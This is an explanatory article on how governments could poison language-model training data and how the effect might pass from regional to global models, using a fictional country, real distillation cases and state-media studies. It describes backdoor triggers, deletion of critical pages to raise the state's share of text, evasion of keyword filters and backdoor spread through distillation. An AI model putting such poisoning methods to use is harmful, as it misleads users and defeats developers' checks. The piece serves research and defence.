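# State poisoning of AI training data and its spread from regional to global models

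## What it means for a government to tamper with training data

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of web pages, books and code, and then from a much smaller set of sample answers and human ratings. Data poisoning means deliberately changing this training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Anyone who can publish text where a web crawler will collect it can attempt this, but a government can also use a national press, a censor's office and a licensing regime.

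The worry is that the effects of a government's tampering could spread from regional models to global ones. A regional model is built or adapted for one country or language, and that country's government can influence its data or developer. A global model is a general-purpose model that people use in many countries and that is outside that government's authority.

### How a model is made, and where data gets in

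Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training nudges them so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

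where $x_t$ is the token that really does come next and $\theta$ stands for the weights. No term in the sum depends on whether a sentence is true or on who wrote it. A phrase that recurs in a thousand documents contributes a thousand times, unless the developer has removed the duplicates.

Language models train on too much text for developers to read carefully. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers therefore scrape the web, and many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then run the pages through a curation pipeline, which extracts plain text from each page's code and filters out duplicates, low-quality documents and documents in the wrong language. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be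 Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that these filters judge whole documents and were not designed to catch hostile insertions.

Post-training shapes how the pretrained model responds to people. In the common method NIST describes, the developer first trains the model on ideal answers. The developer then asks people to compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and uses those predictions as a reward in further training. The datasets of ideal answers and comparisons are small and expensive. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that this makes them easier to influence than a web-scale corpus, because a few misleading examples or compromised raters have more effect.

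Training continues after release. Developers bring out new versions with more recent data, and other firms fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and do the same. Each update introduces new data and can also erase something the model learned at an earlier stage.

A chatbot with a search tool also retrieves documents when a user asks a question. This retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, because the fetched page only enters the model's input and influences that answer. NIST therefore treats control over the documents a system will fetch as a different capability from control over its training data. Taking the page down or switching off the search tool ends the effect on answers, while an effect from training lasts until someone retrains or edits the model.

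In his summary, Hershkovitz counts the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories" as data poisoning, which includes sources that a system consults without training on them, but his chapter of definitions ties the term to the training phase. The narrower sense is better, if only because so much of the public evidence consists of chatbots repeating or citing a propaganda site. When search is on, such an answer is almost no evidence about the model's weights. The same page can reach a model both ways if a crawler collects it for training and a search tool also finds it.

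### Slants, false facts and backdoors

Taruvia, a country invented for this example, has nine million people and its own language, Taruvian, which few foreigners speak. The government owns the main news agency, can order websites offline, and licenses the one company that trains a national model, TaruLM. Many Taruvians also use a global model made abroad.

A government's influence over training data depends more on its country's language than on the country's size. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the influence of state media in countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, on the reasoning that a model answering in a given language relies on its training text in that language. If hardly anyone abroad writes in Taruvian, whoever controls publishing in Taruvia controls most of the Taruvian text about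 Taruvian politics that any model can be trained on, wherever its developer is based.

The first possibility is that the government wants a slant, a general tilt towards its side that needs no special input. TaruLM would describe the president's economic record a little more warmly than the facts warrant, however the user words the question. Slant is a matter of degree, and there is no clear neutral point to measure it from. Graf and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to a completion favouring the attacker's choice. Their untampered models scored between 51% and 57% on average, where perfect neutrality would be 50%. Showing a slant therefore requires comparing the model with another model, or with itself in another language, and a critic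 can always dispute the comparison.

A planted false fact is narrower than a slant. For example, if a dam collapse at Velin killed 300 people, the government might want models to say it killed 12. NIST's nearest category is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on a few chosen queries without changing the rest. The false figure is easier to check than a slant, as long as an independent record of the deaths still exists.

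A backdoor is planted behaviour that is meant to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some other condition. TaruLM might answer ordinary questions well but give useless generalities whenever a question names a banned party. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which it appears anyway. An effective backdoor has a high attack success rate and a false trigger rate near zero, so routine testing on ordinary questions misses it.

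In its account of predictive systems, NIST observes that a backdoor attacker must insert a pattern into both the training data and the input. A government can avoid having to control the input by choosing a trigger that its targets will type unprompted, such as the ruling party's name. But the backdoor then resembles a narrow slant about that party. One way to tell them apart is to ask about the party by describing it without naming it. If the model stops evading the questions, the name was acting as a trigger.

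Much of the technical literature on poisoning focuses on backdoors. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest poisoning attack as adding a trigger to some training examples and changing their labels. State news has neither a trigger nor a label to falsify. Under NIST's broader definition, which fits state news better, an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for cases where an adversary changes the model's parameters directly, for instance by offering others a model that already contains a backdoor.

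### What a government has that other attackers lack

Hershkovitz rightly lists criminals, commercial rivals, insiders and amateurs alongside states as plausible poisoners, and stresses that the barrier to entry is low. But a criminal who wants to change what a model learns about Taruvia has to add text to a web that other people are also writing, while the Taruvian government can write much of that web and remove parts of the rest.

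Waight and colleagues treat state coordination and censorship as two powers that work together, with coordination filling the data with the state's text and censorship removing criticism. Suppose there are 100,000 Taruvian pages about the government, of which the state wrote 10,000, or 10%. If the censor removes 50,000 of the others, the state's share rises to 20% without any new pages. The state could also reach 20% by publishing 12,500 more pages, which is probably cheaper, but models could still learn from every critical page. Deletion also leaves nothing for a filter to find. Read literally, NIST's definition doesn't cover it, because the definition refers to inserting and modifying samples. The main obstacle to deletion is that archives abroad may hold copies from before the purge.

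Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could saturate the web text of a lower-resource language more easily than that of English, though they did not test this. Money also makes tampering easier. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets have not faced the financial pressure that has weakened the press in democracies, and that they often leave their articles free to read. Crawlers can collect those articles, while paywalls may keep them from collecting competitors' articles.

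Unlike other attackers, a government has legal authority over domestic developers. It can tell them which sources to use, which answers to reward and what to test before release. It can also wait for results. Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning, a manipulation that stays inactive until a crisis or a trigger activates it. This is more useful to an intelligence service, which may plan over years, than to an attacker who wants a quick return.

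How much a government can change depends on where it stands in relation to the developer.

| Level of access | Where it enters | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on the open web | Pretraining of any model that uses the crawl; also retrieval | How common a claim or phrase is in a language: mostly slants and false facts, backdoors in principle | Crawlers miss pages, filters drop them, and later training may dilute the effect |
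| Supplying datasets or annotators | Pretraining, sample answers, ratings | Which answers the model learns to treat as good; any of the three effects, on chosen topics | People can read a small dataset, check its provenance (the record of where it came from) or go to another supplier |
| Directing a domestic developer | Every stage, including filters, weights and tests | Nearly everything about the regional model | The order stops at the border, and many employees may know of it |
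| Placing an insider | Whatever that person's job touches, possibly at a global developer | Source lists, filters, labels or weights | Access controls, review by colleagues, and the risk of exposure |

The rows cannot be ranked on a single scale, because they differ in both control and reach. Directing the company behind TaruLM gives the government almost complete control of TaruLM but no direct control over the global model. Publishing on the web gives it weak control over any one model but some chance of influencing all of them. An insider at a foreign laboratory would combine reach with precision. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) warns that insiders could bypass verification or manipulate data curation, but it presents this as a possibility and not as something that has happened. Hershkovitz writes in his summary that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but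 he concedes in his chapter on training pipelines that attacks on the training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical. The more cautious statement is the better guide to insider threats.

"Poisoning" may be the wrong word when a government orders its own company to tamper with its training data, because the company is not being deceived. But a foreign firm that later downloads TaruLM's weights and builds a product on them may not know about the order, and for that firm the result is hard to tell from an attack.

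### Deliberate tampering and ordinary propaganda

Governments were scripting newspaper articles long before anyone trained a language model on them. Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or selects, wherever it appears. They compare its effect on models to data poisoning but add that it requires no intent, and they believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. On that view, a ministry writes for its citizens, a crawler collects the text, and a developer on another continent trains a model on it. They link this process to a pattern in which models give answers more favorable to the rulers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, an article in the political-science publication Good Authority, describes an audit of 38 countries that found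 the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.5.

By contrast, some material was apparently produced for machines. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) judges that the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items, is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. That is an analyst's inference about purpose, and even if it is correct, it does not establish that the operation worked. Material produced without models in mind can also have a large effect on them.

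A scripted editorial affects training in the same way whether it was written for people or for models, but its purpose affects what a developer should expect next. Propaganda written for people has to stay readable and appear where people look, and propagandists have no reason to change it when a training-data filter starts to catch it. Someone targeting models will adapt to the filter. The effect on the model can also be evidence of intent. A slant is weak evidence, because ordinary propaganda would be expected to produce one too. A false death toll could come from either propaganda or an attack. A backdoor that fires on an arbitrary string of characters has no innocent explanation in journalism, so finding one would come close to proving intent, though it would not show who was responsible.

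### Five links from a regional model to a global one

Return to the Velin dam. For the false toll of 12 to reach users of the global model by way of TaruLM, five things have to happen:

1. The government tampers with the data, by planting the figure in news reports and having other accounts removed.
2. TaruLM learns it, and gives the figure with its search tool switched off.
3. Something carries it outward. TaruLM's answers may end up on public web pages. A foreign developer may practise distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Someone may build on TaruLM's weights, or pool updates with its developer in federated learning, where several sites compute changes to a model on their own data and a centre combines them.
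4. The global model learns it from whatever arrived.
5. The effect survives the global model's own post-training.

Write $A_1$ to $A_5$ for these events. The probability that all of them happen is

$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_5) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)\,P(A_4 \mid A_1, A_2, A_3)\,P(A_5 \mid A_1, \dots, A_4)$$

where the bar means "given that". This is an identity of probability theory and assumes nothing about independence. Put in some purely invented values, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25. The first two events are likely and none of the others is far-fetched, yet the product is 0.0162, or about 1.6%. An argument that shows each step to be plausible has not shown the whole to be probable.

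Graf and colleagues multiply probabilities in the same way, using measured values, for a much shorter chain, in which an attacker posts a comment on someone else's web page in the hope that it enters a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled. In simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success. Earlier experiments had found 250 tampered pages sufficient for a backdoor, and getting that many into the corpus would take about 186,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages. But an attacker can see which pages take comments, and trying only those reduces the number to roughly 6,300. (That last figure is derived from their numbers; the paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages, allowing for lower odds of inclusion.) In the access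 table, each level of access similarly raises one or more of the factors towards 1, and a government that directs TaruLM's developer largely controls the first two links.

The 0.13% estimate comes from a single English-language pipeline, where a filter that discards text in other languages removed well over half of the text that reached it. Taruvian text would go through different filters, so the estimate cannot simply be applied to Taruvia.

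Most errors come from overlooking the words "given that". Suppose researchers put 10,000 copies of a false claim straight into a model's pretraining data and find that it survives post-training half the time. The fifth link is conditional on the four before it, and what gets through those might be forty paraphrases, translated into English, half of them with the number garbled, so the experiment's 0.5 is not the probability for that link. Laboratory results can be multiplied together only if each experiment starts from roughly the state in which the previous one ended, and experimenters working separately have little reason to arrange that.

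A slant can also get through a link in weakened form. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the heaviest dose of tampered text moved the preference score by 19 points after pretraining but by only 2.6 after instruction tuning, a form of post-training on sample answers. Whether the effect survived depends on how large an effect counts, so anyone who puts a probability on the fifth link has to set that size first. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the study doesn't show what the same dose would do to a commercial one.

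Tampering may be more likely to reach the global model than the invented 1.6% suggests, for two reasons. First, a government can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1.6% chance, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is about 55%. The real chance is probably lower, because a filter that stops the first attempt will probably stop the others. Second, the text may reach the global model without passing through TaruLM. If a crawler picks up the ministry's articles and a foreign developer trains on them, the tampered data goes directly into the global model, and the second link's probability no longer belongs in the calculation. A tampered answer in the global model therefore does not prove that the data passed through the regional one. To show that, an investigator would need to find something TaruLM added, such as a mistake that the ministry's articles do not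 contain.

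## How data, outputs and weights pass between regional and global models

TaruLM is imaginary, but real developers train models on answers from each other's models and build products on each other's weights. Some publish the details in a model card, the document released with a model that describes its data, training and test results. Other details come out in disputes between rivals. This evidence can establish exposure, meaning that a route between two models exists and somebody uses it. Contamination, meaning that tampered content travelled the route, is much harder to establish because an investigator also has to know what passed along it and who put it there.

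Most of the cases below involve Chinese companies, whose models are hard to classify as regional or global. Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models have users worldwide, but the Chinese government has authority over their developers. That authority would make tampering possible, so the models count as regional for tracing state influence.

| Route | Who controls the step | What a developer can check |
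|---|---|---|
| Web archives and public datasets | The archive picks the pages, and each developer filters them | Quality, language and duplication, by software; nobody reads most of the text |
| Another model's answers, used as training data | The teacher's owner shapes the answers; the student's developer writes the prompts and decides what to keep | Format, and in maths and code whether the answer is right |
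| A product built on published weights | The original developer until release, then whoever adapts the model | Performance on tests; the weights themselves are unreadable |
| Ratings, user feedback and pooled updates | The raters or sites, and the developer who chose them | Whether raters agree with one another; in federated learning, only the changes to the model |

### Web archives and public datasets

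The American chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, on 4 June 2026. Its model card (NVIDIA, 2026) gives an unusually full list of the training data, covering 226 datasets and 14.8 trillion tokens. For English, NVIDIA used Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2025. For fifteen other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Arabic, it used three recent snapshots, which yielded 812.7 billion tokens.

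The Common Crawl Foundation decides which pages enter the archive, and NVIDIA decides which of them to keep, but NVIDIA's filtering was weaker outside English. The company had no reliable multilingual classifiers (models that score the quality of a page), so it used heuristic filters, which are simple rules, and dropped some of them for languages in which they worked badly. Such rules typically check surface features like length and repetition, so articles from a state news agency, which employs professional writers and editors, should pass easily.

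NVIDIA also publishes its final training data, some of it behind an approval step, so other developers can train on the same Chinese and Russian pages without using Common Crawl themselves. Those developers inherit NVIDIA's filtering decisions and may not repeat the checks.

### Another model's answers

The most publicised transfers are from global models to Chinese ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to improve their own models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and some 150,000, or about 1%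 of the total, to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's small share contained the most politically interesting material. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe rewrites of politically sensitive queries. If so, a developer subject to Chinese censorship used an American model to help it handle forbidden subjects, presumably to produce training examples for its own model. China's rules would still have determined which subjects were forbidden, with Claude supplying only some of the wording.

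OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and other Chinese firms in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives dated 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described pipelines that generate synthetic data, clean it at scale and then train on preferences. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that went further. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was likely aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*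 (2026). Being aware of the extraction is much weaker than directing it, and the agencies accused the firms of taking capabilities from American models, not of putting anything into them.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He regards the allegations as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

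There is stronger evidence that the exchanges took place than of their effect on the finished models. Anthropic, which can see its own traffic, says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its introduction. That looks much more like data collection than ordinary use. But Anthropic cannot see how much Claude's answers changed the finished models, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's disclosures nor the government's quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

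When a Chinese model is trained on an American model's answers, whoever controls the American teacher could influence the Chinese student, since a student trained on doctored answers may learn from them. This arrangement doesn't let the Chinese government influence a global model, but that government has an opportunity to do so when a foreign developer uses a Chinese teacher.

NVIDIA did this openly and on a large scale. Two of its pretraining datasets contain text that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B generated or translated from Common Crawl pages, although a Mistral model wrote an unstated share of one of them. The two datasets total about 806 billion tokens, equal to 5.4% of the 14.8 trillion on NVIDIA's list. A model that rewrites a page partly determines what is kept from it. When rewriting an honest article about the 300 deaths at Velin, the model could change the number or omit it, and a filter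 that checked the original article would find nothing wrong.

Much of the other material that Chinese models wrote for Nemotron is mathematics, code and science, which leave little room for politics. A few datasets leave more room for it. Another Qwen model produced 35 billion tokens of "fact-seeking" text from a dataset called FineWiki, and a third, together with a Mistral model, produced 15.2 million tokens from collections of moral stories and social norms. That last dataset is tiny, but a slant would be easiest to express in text on those subjects.

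NVIDIA relied on automatic checks to verify its synthetic post-training data, such as compilers for code and numerical checks for mathematics. It also audited the data and found that some teacher models occasionally produced reasoning and answers that aligned with particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". In response, it deleted every example that matched a set of keywords and text patterns.

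This is good evidence that politically slanted text can pass from a teacher model into another company's training set, because NVIDIA had no obvious reason to invent the problem. It isn't evidence of state tampering, since NVIDIA names neither the teachers nor the countries, and a model could pick up nationalism from ordinary newspapers. The keyword filter was a limited remedy because it catches only listed terms, and an answer that leaves out a banned party may contain none of them. NVIDIA describes the filter as part of preparing post-training data, so it may not have been applied to the 806 billion tokens of rewritten and translated web text.

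Checking the teacher model itself is even harder. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Alibaba, observe in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* that users of third-party teachers often have difficulty verifying whether a teacher contains hidden conditional behaviour. They study on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempts and the teacher supplies token-by-token probabilities to correct them. The final stage of Nemotron's training used a version of this technique, and NVIDIA's summary of that stage refers only to "strong teacher models". Experiments are needed to determine whether a backdoor would survive such training.

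The two flows can also form a loop. The September advisory lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot as companies that extracted answers from American models, and NVIDIA used models from all four to generate training data. A phrase might therefore start in Claude, pass into a Chinese model and return to an American one. Nobody has shown that this happened to any particular phrase, but the possibility makes it harder to trace the source of a quirk, because one shared by Qwen and Nemotron may not have started in Qwen.

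### Products built on another company's weights

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), that it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

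Moonshot controlled what went into Kimi K2.5, and Cursor controlled everything done to it afterwards. Cursor's customers controlled neither, and at first they didn't know there was another company's model to inspect. They could see test results. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* gives Composer 2 a score of 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, against 44.2 for the previous version. A coding benchmark like this measures whether a model writes working programs, so it would miss a slant about Chinese politics and probably a backdoor too.

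A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that its successor, Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026, started from the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and that Cursor's share had risen to 85%. If both figures count compute in the same way, Cursor did nearly twice as much training of its own the second time. But these shares don't measure how much each stage influenced the model, and extra training on programming may leave its answers about Taiwan unchanged.

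Those beliefs hardly matter in a coding assistant, but a hidden tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances would matter a great deal, so a product's purpose should decide what its maker tests for. This particular dependence may be temporary, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is now training new models from scratch.

Weights also pass from global to regional developers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions that DeepSeek used reasoning data from its R1 model to train smaller Qwen and Llama models. The Llama versions therefore had an American base, made by Meta, and further training by a Chinese company. A company that picks such a model because its name contains "Llama" would be checking the origin of the base model but not of the further training.

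Cursor's choice of a Chinese base was not unusual. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models) on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The share with a Chinese base rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, when Qwen alone accounted for 69%. The share with a European base fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a separate analysis by Stanford researchers, which put the Chinese share of new fine-tuned models at 63% in September 2025.

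Counts of derivative models vary by source. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face and Alibaba may define derivatives differently, or Alibaba may be including models on other sites. Lambert and Brand use a stricter count, which ignores derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer.

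Even the strict count measures potential exposure, not the amount of foreign influence. It relies on a tag that records a model's parent but not where the person adapting it lives. If a student in Shanghai fine-tunes Qwen, the result counts toward the Chinese share even though nothing has crossed a border. The count also misses Composer 2, which put a Chinese base into an American commercial product, because Cursor keeps its weights private. Most derivatives probably have very few users, so a single successful product can matter more than ten thousand uploads.

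Businesses outside the United States and China are also building on Qwen. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes it through its cloud platform to enterprise customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa. If a firm there adapted Qwen for its own language, the resulting model would serve that region but would be built on a base model that another government can influence.

### Ratings, feedback and pooled updates

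NVIDIA's list also includes a dataset called "Synthetic Human Preference". Eleven models generated it, nine from Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot and two from Mistral. The name suggests that the models wrote answers for comparison, chose between them, or both. If they chose between answers, Chinese models' choices replaced those of human raters, and NVIDIA controlled the step only by deciding which models to use.

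NVIDIA doesn't disclose the size of this dataset. It lists the dataset with the pretraining data, although preferences usually belong to post-training, so it's unclear whether the filter for nationalistic narratives covered it. Even if it did, the filter would have been of limited use, because when a rater prefers the blander of two acceptable answers about a protest, neither answer may contain anything a keyword search would catch. The preference shows up only across many comparisons.

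Ratings have reportedly flowed the other way too. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's requests included rubric-based grading, in which DeepSeek allegedly had Claude mark answers against set criteria. Such marks can be used to train the reward model for post-training. If DeepSeek used them this way, Anthropic's choices about what makes a good answer would have shaped a Chinese model, apparently without Anthropic intending it.

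Ordinary users also contribute data. NVIDIA's public sources include LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Anyone who could use the chatbots could add to it, so a government could have had staff do so while posing as ordinary users. The dataset is evidence only that this was possible.

Federated learning makes poisoning harder to trace, because it protects private data by sending the central developer model updates without the text used to produce them. A developer that accepted updates from TaruLM's makers would have to judge them by their effect on the combined model.

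### Has anyone traced the whole journey?

None of the cases above supplies evidence for all five links between a government's tampering and a global model's answers.

NVIDIA's case comes closest to showing the whole chain, because its staff caught slanted text after a teacher model had produced it and before it could be used to train Nemotron. But nobody has connected the slant to a government's instructions or shown that it affected Nemotron. NVIDIA deleted the examples it recognised, so any effect would have to come from those it missed. In Cursor's case, both companies confirm that one model was built from the other, so the newer model was exposed, but it is not known whether it was contaminated. The large distillation disputes mainly concern outputs passing from global models to regional ones.

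This offers no reassurance, because companies released the information to describe a product, accuse a rival or answer an awkward question, and none of them was looking for signs of a foreign government's interference. Cursor's use of Kimi was lawful, Moonshot welcomed it and everyone involved knew about it, yet it became public only because curious users uncovered it. A ministry that had planted a false death toll would have good reason to hide what it had done.

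Documentation like NVIDIA's at least makes a search possible. Suppose a model trained on its published data gave the toll at Velin as 12. An investigator could look for the figure in the released datasets, see which teacher model had generated the passage, and ask that same version of the teacher the question without a search tool. If the teacher also gave 12 and the original web page had the correct number, the error would have entered at the rewriting step. The investigator would still have to find out why the teacher produced the wrong number. For a company like TaruLM's developer, the explanation would be in training records that the government can order it not to release.

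## State media in training data and its effect on answers

Six studies that Waight and colleagues published together in *Nature* in May 2026 provide the fullest evidence that a government's press can influence global models without passing through a regional model. The first five studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. The researchers concede that each result on its own has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on how consistent the six results are with each other.

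The researchers chose China partly because the state's interventions in its press can be traced. The first two studies use two collections of articles to represent state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that members of the team had earlier traced to government scripts. Both commercial and party newspapers printed these scripts, so readers would not necessarily have known who wrote them. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's political thought that Alibaba developed, reportedly in coordination with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

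### Scripted text in an open dataset

The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part contains about 189 million documents. Waight and colleagues represented each document as a list of counts, one for every five-word sequence, and measured how closely two lists agreed:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

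Here $a$ and $b$ are the two lists. The score is 0 when the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match. To check that threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied the other or both had copied a third document. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Most of the matches are not accidental, though a few probably are.

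About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part. The rate was higher for documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

The matches outnumber the pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own web address by about 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because it sets text copied anywhere on the web against pages hosted at one address. Searching for passages copied from Wikipedia in the same way, using a collection of roughly similar size, gave a fairer ratio of 12 to 1, which is still large.

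Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known Chinese government or news site, so a developer who blocked every known state outlet would still take in most of this text. The ten addresses with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matched pages shared only some passages with the state's articles. The researchers think that Common Crawl collects outlets that have to carry the scripts and that, probably more often, standard official phrasing spreads across the Chinese internet.

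The count shows that the text is in a dataset anyone can use for training. It can't show which documents were copied from which, whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained on CulturaX, or whether the text changed any model's answers. It also leaves out most of the state's influence, because it covers only two collections and can't include the pages that censors removed.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

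Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models. Language models memorise a small part of their training text, mostly passages that recur often. Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media, and a second set characteristic of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorised if the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

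The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as many as from the second set. The second set is a demanding standard because the examples in the paper's supplement are largely website boilerplate, such as the notice, found on a great many Chinese pages, that republishing an article doesn't imply agreement with it. The state examples include slogans about the "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences".

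The researchers deliberately chose the phrases that a model was most likely to have memorised, so these percentages don't measure how much of the training data was state media. A model could also have learned a slogan from a local government notice or a student's essay. The researchers therefore ran a harder test with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of those too, which makes it difficult to argue that the companies' data contained no scripted news. Memorisation is evidence of exposure but not of a slant, because a model can recite a slogan and still describe the party critically.

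### What more of it does to a model

The third study is the best evidence about cause because it is the only one of the six that changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues started with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining in three runs of 64,000 documents each. The first run used news scripted by the government, the second used state-controlled but unscripted news with similar topics, dates and lengths, and the third used ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length.

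The team saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, gave each copy the same instruction tuning in English, and asked the copies 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction tuning, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new model's answer about half the time.

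With Chinese questions, the model won almost 80% of the time after training on only 6,400 scripted articles. Unscripted state news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web pages had the smallest. For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on ordinary pages answered yes. The model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy but a democracy. The one trained on unscripted state news also answered no, but described a political system with hybrid features.

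The dose curve is steep at the start. With the first tenth of the documents, the model reached a win rate of almost 80%, about three-fifths of the way from 50% to the maximum of 100%. But the win rate measures how often the new model's answer was warmer, not how much warmer, so a model that was very slightly warmer on every question would score 100%.

Because the three runs used similar documents, neither the Chinese language nor the choice of news topics can explain the whole effect. Something about the scripted text itself moved the model further. The effect also persisted through a round of post-training, but that training was in English and wasn't designed to remove it.

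The 6,400 figure should not be carried over to commercial models. Llama 2 had so little Chinese that each new article had few others to compete with. The articles also came at the end of pretraining, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. The team saved computing power by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original weights alone, which a company building a model from scratch would not do. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they describe the whole exercise as demonstrating a plausible mechanism and say that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. (Whether a fixed number of documents can be enough in a much larger model is a question that researchers have mostly studied with backdoors.)

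### Why the effect is strongest in the state's own language

A model learns how to continue Chinese text mainly from Chinese documents. If the government wrote many of the documents on a subject, the model's most likely answer to a question in Chinese will often use the government's wording. The answer to the same question in English depends more on English text, where that wording is rarer.

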